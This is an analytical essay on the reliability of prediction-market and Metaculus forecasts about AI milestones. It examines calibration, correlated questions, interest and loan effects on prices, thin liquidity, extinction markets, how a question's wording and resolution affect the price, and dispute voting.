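The Olympiad gold medal is serious evidence against the superforecasters' numbers on AI, but Manifold's 27% for a Millennium Prize problem holds up fairly well. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the superforecasters were right to give Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the correct figure was 30%. The gold medal is 13 times as likely if the figure was 30%, so the person should now be only about 59% sure that the superforecasters were right. If the alternative to Manifold's 27% is 60%, the same calculation lowers the person's confidence only from 95% to about 90%.

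These examples are also selected. People remember the 2.3% because it came true, and forget the 1% forecasts that came to nothing.

Even so, the misses fit poorly with the general finding that long shots are overpriced. Adjusting the forecasts by Kalshi's average long-horizon slope of 1.32 would have lowered Manifold's 27% to 21%, LEAP's 10% to 5% and the superforecasters' 2.3% to 0.7%, making each one less accurate.

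A little evidence suggests that AI forecasts need the usual correction. Prieto fitted a slope to 23 yes-or-no AI questions from an earlier Metaculus series, answered by strong forecasters and AI safety experts. The slope is about 2.1, which would lower long shots even more than the usual correction does. The 95% interval runs from 1.0, meaning no correction, to 6.9.

Both findings could be true, because a slope above 1 pushes prices away from 50% in both directions and can't correct an error that runs in only one direction. If forecasters consistently underestimate what AI will be able to do, the correction also needs a positive intercept, which raises every probability. With a slope of 1.32, keeping a 10% forecast at 10% requires an intercept of 0.70, which would raise a 50% forecast to 67%. That intercept is larger than the average of 0.41 that Le found in crypto. It would also be wrong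 for much of the AI record, since forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, computing power and public concern.

It's unclear whether to lower or raise a long-shot price on an AI milestone, and it will take a lot of data to find out. Telling a true rate of 5% from one of 2.5% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 300 independent questions, and AI questions are rarely independent.

### Many questions, few independent tests

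When OpenAI announced o3, the best scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both jumped. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. A forecaster who underestimates the next model will probably be too low on all five, so those errors shouldn't be counted as five independent mistakes.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If *n* questions have errors with an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), they carry about as much information as

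n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 64 yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's 2023 reply are worth about nine. That weakens both sides of the argument about whether the site beat chance. Metaculus ran a simulation in which even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, but it assumed that the questions were independent. With correlated questions, luck would play a larger part.

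The Olympiad medal and the three benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so these four surprises may count as only one or two independent misses. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results came ten weeks apart, during the same surge in AI's mathematical ability.

Traders seem to treat these questions as linked. In the week the Riemann proof was announced, the price of a Kalshi contract on whether someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

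A run of successes should be discounted in the same way. If AI improves at the expected pace for a year, forecasters who extended the trend will score well on dozens of questions at once, and may then be wrong on all similar questions when the pace changes. Grouping questions by the model releases that decided them and scoring each group once would partly correct for this.

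## How payoffs and wording affect the price of an AI market

Traders can have an accurate view of AI and still produce a misleading price, because the price also depends on when the contract pays, whether the winner can spend the money, and how the outcome will be decided.

### Money tied up for years

On Polymarket, $1 of collateral stays locked for every pair of shares, one YES and one NO, according to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*. If the YES buyer pays 15 cents, the NO buyer pays the other 85.

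Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, the market resolves in four years, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A NO share will pay $1 with 99% probability, but not for four years, so today it is worth

0.99 / 1.04^4 ≈ $0.85

A YES price of almost 15 cents can persist even if every trader knows that the true chance is 1%, because pushing it down means buying NO for more than about 85 cents, and traders would earn more from a savings account.

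These traders wouldn't buy YES at 15 cents either, since they value a YES share at less than a cent. They don't trade at any price between those limits, so the price stays wherever enthusiasts or the last person to trade left it. The width of this range depends only on the interest rate and the time left. At 4% a year, it is about 4 cents with one year left, 15 cents with four and 32 cents with ten.

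The dead zone shrinks as the deadline approaches. With a year left, the NO share in the example is worth 95 cents, so YES can't stay much above 5 cents. The price of an AI long shot could therefore fall from 15 cents to 5 over three years even if no one learned anything new about AI.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a blog post, explains that discounting future payoffs raises prices below 50% and lowers prices above it. This may partly explain why Le found that prices far from resolution are too close to 50%. Traders can reduce the effect by selling early, but only if they expect the price to move in their favor soon.

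### Interest and loans

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, for US users with an average balance of at least $250. Compared with savings at 4%, a trader gives up only half a percentage point a year, and the YES price in the example can't stay above about 3 cents. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, and a trader may have a better option than savings. If the trader expects to earn 8% a year elsewhere, the limit rises back to about 16 cents.

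Polymarket has been more selective. In March 2026 it paid a 4% "holding reward" on 13 listed events, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Putin would leave office before 2027. None of them was about AI. Its documentation still offered the reward in May, but only for eligible markets. Unless the list has since grown to include AGI markets, someone who bets on AGI there gets no reward to offset the interest they give up while waiting.

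Manifold instead lends users their stakes back. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a scheme in which each day a user borrows 1% of the mana still tied up in a bet, interest-free, and repays it when the market resolves. The post argues that this barely helps. In its example, a user bets 100 mana on a fair coin, the bet pays off in a week, and the user values a payment 1% less for each day it is delayed. The wait makes the bet worth −6.8 mana without loans and −6.6 with them. If Manifold paid 1% interest a day instead, the bet would be worth −0.07.

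A week is too short to judge the loans, though, because they return only about 7% of the stake in that time. In a four-year market, they return 97% of it in the first year. In the earlier example, with savings at 4%, the loans would lower the limit on the YES price from 15 cents to about 2 cents, slightly lower than Kalshi's interest would bring it.

But Manifold limits the loans. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), announced in January, brought back free daily loans and dropped a 5% interest payment, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. It also capped a user's total borrowing at 100% of net worth. Anyone who reaches the cap has to choose between long markets and short ones, and the short ones pay sooner. One user with 121,000 mana and slightly more than that in loans complained of seeing a return of over 5% on a three-year market and having "no way to invest".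 That user had been making about 4,000 mana a month, or 3% of net worth, which is a much higher rate than 5% over three years.

Manifold's paid loans don't solve this because they cost 0.03% a day, which compounds to 11.6% a year. Metaculus avoids the problem because nobody has to put up money to forecast, but its users have little to gain from updating a forecast that won't resolve until 2035.

### A few traders can set the price

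Very little money can move the price in a thin market. A simple version of the formula Manifold uses to set prices shows why. A pool holds YES and NO shares, and the implied probability is the number of NO shares divided by the total. Each trade must leave the product of the numbers of YES and NO shares unchanged.

Suppose the pool starts with 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, which implies a probability of 50%. Someone who spends 50 mana on YES adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out YES shares until the product of the two share counts is back to 10,000. That leaves 150 NO shares and 66.7 YES shares, which implies 69%. If the pool had started with 10,000 shares of each kind, the same 50 mana would have moved the probability only to 50.2%.

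On Kalshi and Polymarket, how far a trade moves the price depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price. If traders have offered only $300 worth of YES shares between 10 and 20 cents, one person can double the implied probability from 10% to 20% by spending $300.

Other traders can push the price back, but they need to expect enough profit to make it worth their time. Someone who is sure that a YES price of 5 cents should be 1 cent can buy 100 NO shares for $95 and expect to make $4, but reading the rules of an AI contract carefully could take an hour, and the money would be tied up for years. In a deep market, the same person could buy 10,000 NO shares and expect to make $400, but a thin market doesn't have that many for sale at 95 cents.

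### Markets on human extinction

Neither interest nor more liquidity can fix a market on human extinction, because YES bettors can't collect if they're right. A YES share is valuable only to someone who hopes to resell it. A NO share pays $1 in every future in which anyone can spend it. Savings are also useless after extinction, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect how a NO share compares with savings. With savings at 4%, a NO share in a ten-year extinction market is worth about 68 cents whether the buyer puts the risk at 1% or 50%. The YES price could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 32 cents without reflecting the risk.

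Removing the money doesn't help. Metaculus has a question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and in the second half of 2026 its 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance. They may well have been sincere, but only survivors can calculate a score, and the Brier score is then the square of the forecast. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% therefore gets the best possible score by answering 0%.

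A market on human extinction can only be scored if people survive, so every one that is scored will have resolved NO. On a site like Calibration City, extinction would therefore look overpriced at any price above zero, whatever the true risk had been.

One way around this is to pay the pessimist first, so that they can spend the money before any catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. But such a bet is also a loan, at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Somebody who would otherwise borrow on a credit card at 20% should accept those terms even if they think AI is perfectly safe. The optimist also has to trust the borrower to repay. So the terms people accept depend on their finances as well as on their view of the risk.

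Another option is a market on a smaller disaster, such as AI killing a million people. Winners could collect their money, but someone would still have to estimate how often a disaster of that size would lead to extinction, and extinction might come without a smaller disaster first. A third option is to pay people for predicting what a panel of experts will say about the risk next year. That resolves quickly, but it rewards people for matching the panel even if the panel is wrong.

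### What the wording does to a price

Even when traders can collect, they are betting on how a question resolves, which may differ from what happened. The probability of a YES resolution is

P(YES) = P(event) · P(YES | event) + P(no event) · P(YES | no event)

where P(YES | event) is the chance that the question resolves YES if the event happens. Suppose an AI milestone has a 30% chance, the question would recognise it 80% of the time, and there is a 10% chance of a false YES if the milestone isn't reached. The fair price is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, or 31 cents.

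That is close to 30% only because the two errors nearly cancel out. Other error rates give very different prices:

| Chance of the event | YES if it happens | YES if it doesn't | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 31 cents |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 45 cents |
| 30% | 40% | 2% | 13 cents |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 6 cents |

The last row shows that the price of a market on a rare AI disaster can come mostly from the chance of a mistaken YES resolution. That chance accounts for five-sixths of the price here, even though the question always resolves YES after a real disaster and rarely does so otherwise.

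Anyone who knew both error rates could work backwards from the price. If *h* is the chance of YES when the event happens and *f* the chance when it doesn't, then

P(event) = (price − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

But no market quotes *h* or *f*, and when the two are close, a small error in either changes the answer a lot.

A calibration study can't detect any of this. In the second row, 45% of such questions resolve YES, so a price of 45 cents is calibrated even though it is 15 points above the chance of the event. The formula also leaves out voided questions, such as the one on OpenAI's persuasion risk rating. If traders get their money back when a question is voided, the price applies only to cases where the question is not voided.

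### Tests, announcements and leaderboards

Three kinds of AI question show how different these errors can be. One Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
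- the mathematics section of the SAT, at the level of the top quarter of students
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the system must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

In October 2025, the median forecast was October 17, 2027. By June 2026 it had moved to June 23, 2028. Later in 2026 it moved earlier, to September 3, 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

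Much of that uncertainty may be about the tests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one in which people try to catch the system out, and noted that the prize no longer runs. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous. In February 2026, the AI commentator Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But Mollick credited the other three tests to three different models, and the four-test question requires one system to pass them all.

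So the median is a forecast of when somebody will show that one system passes a list of tests from 2020. A sufficiently general system could exist for some time before anyone has a reason to try it on an old video game. A system could also meet a question's criteria without being AGI. Metaculus has a stricter question on "general AI", with a median of November 2030, and Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will be comfortable calling the system that meets those criteria AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that the creator won't be, though very few people had traded.

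A company's announcement is easier to verify. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows a June 2026 Kalshi market whose prices implied a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031. The company has to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" doesn't count.

If Kalshi paid no interest and savings earned 4%, the 73-cent price would be compatible with any probability from about 68% to 87%. Kalshi's interest narrows that range to between 72% and 75%. This fairly precise estimate is of what companies will say, which may differ from what they have built. A company that has built AGI might avoid the word for legal or political reasons, and a start-up looking for attention might use it early. The possibility of an early claim by a start-up probably helps to explain why prices were lower for OpenAI alone. In April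 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030, while the chance for any company was 71% two months later.

Manifold's traders were more cautious about AGI itself. In late 2025, according to The Information, they thought AGI was about as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. They and the Kalshi traders could both be right, because companies may announce AGI years before most people would agree that it exists.

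Settling a contract by a leaderboard leaves even less room for argument. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* sets the terms for contracts on which company has the best coding model. A YES share in a company pays $1 if one of its models has the highest coding average on the LiveBench website at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. If companies tie, their shares split the dollar. In June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026?* showed prices for the December 31, 2026 contracts of 62 cents for Anthropic, 31 for OpenAI and 6 for Google.

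If a company without its own contract comes first, every YES share expires worthless and only NO holders get paid. The 62% includes that possibility, but rescaling the listed prices to add up to 100% assumes it can't happen. Here the prices already added up to 99%, so rescaling changes them very little.

Small differences in the rules can matter more. Polymarket's similar contract for March 31 used the ranking at noon and broke ties alphabetically, according to Struct's *Will Zai have the best AI model for coding on March 31*. If Anthropic and OpenAI had tied for first, an Anthropic share would have paid $1 on Polymarket and 50 cents under Kalshi's rules.

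Both platforms' prices estimate who will be first on one website at one moment, not how far ahead the winner will be or how good any of the models are. They also may not reflect the best available information, because Kalshi bans anyone with material non-public information from trading. That ban presumably covers employees who know when the next model will come out.

### How token holders settle disputed wording

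When a market's rules are ambiguous, the price also depends on who decides the outcome. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. This discourages careless voting but also gives each holder a reason to vote for whatever the others seem likely to choose.

In June 2026 such a vote decided whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The rules required a statement that hostilities had ended or would "permanently cease", or some other clear sign of a lasting end (The Block, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*). Traders had traded nearly $354 million on this and related contracts (Chepkova,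 2026, *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*).

Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. Before voting closed, more than 99% of the votes cast were for YES, and Struct's *Will the US Iran deal be physically signed by June 30* showed the contract at 100%. By then the price was a forecast of the vote and couldn't show how likely the peace was to last.

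Kalshi's own reviewers can reach a different answer than Polymarket does from the same facts. Both platforms had contracts on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, where Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but didn't audibly sing. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* reports that Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi interpreted its terms more conservatively. Deciding whether an AI system is "general" would be harder. If a loosely worded AGI contract on Polymarket ended in a dispute, its final price would be traders' forecast of what the token holders will call AGI.
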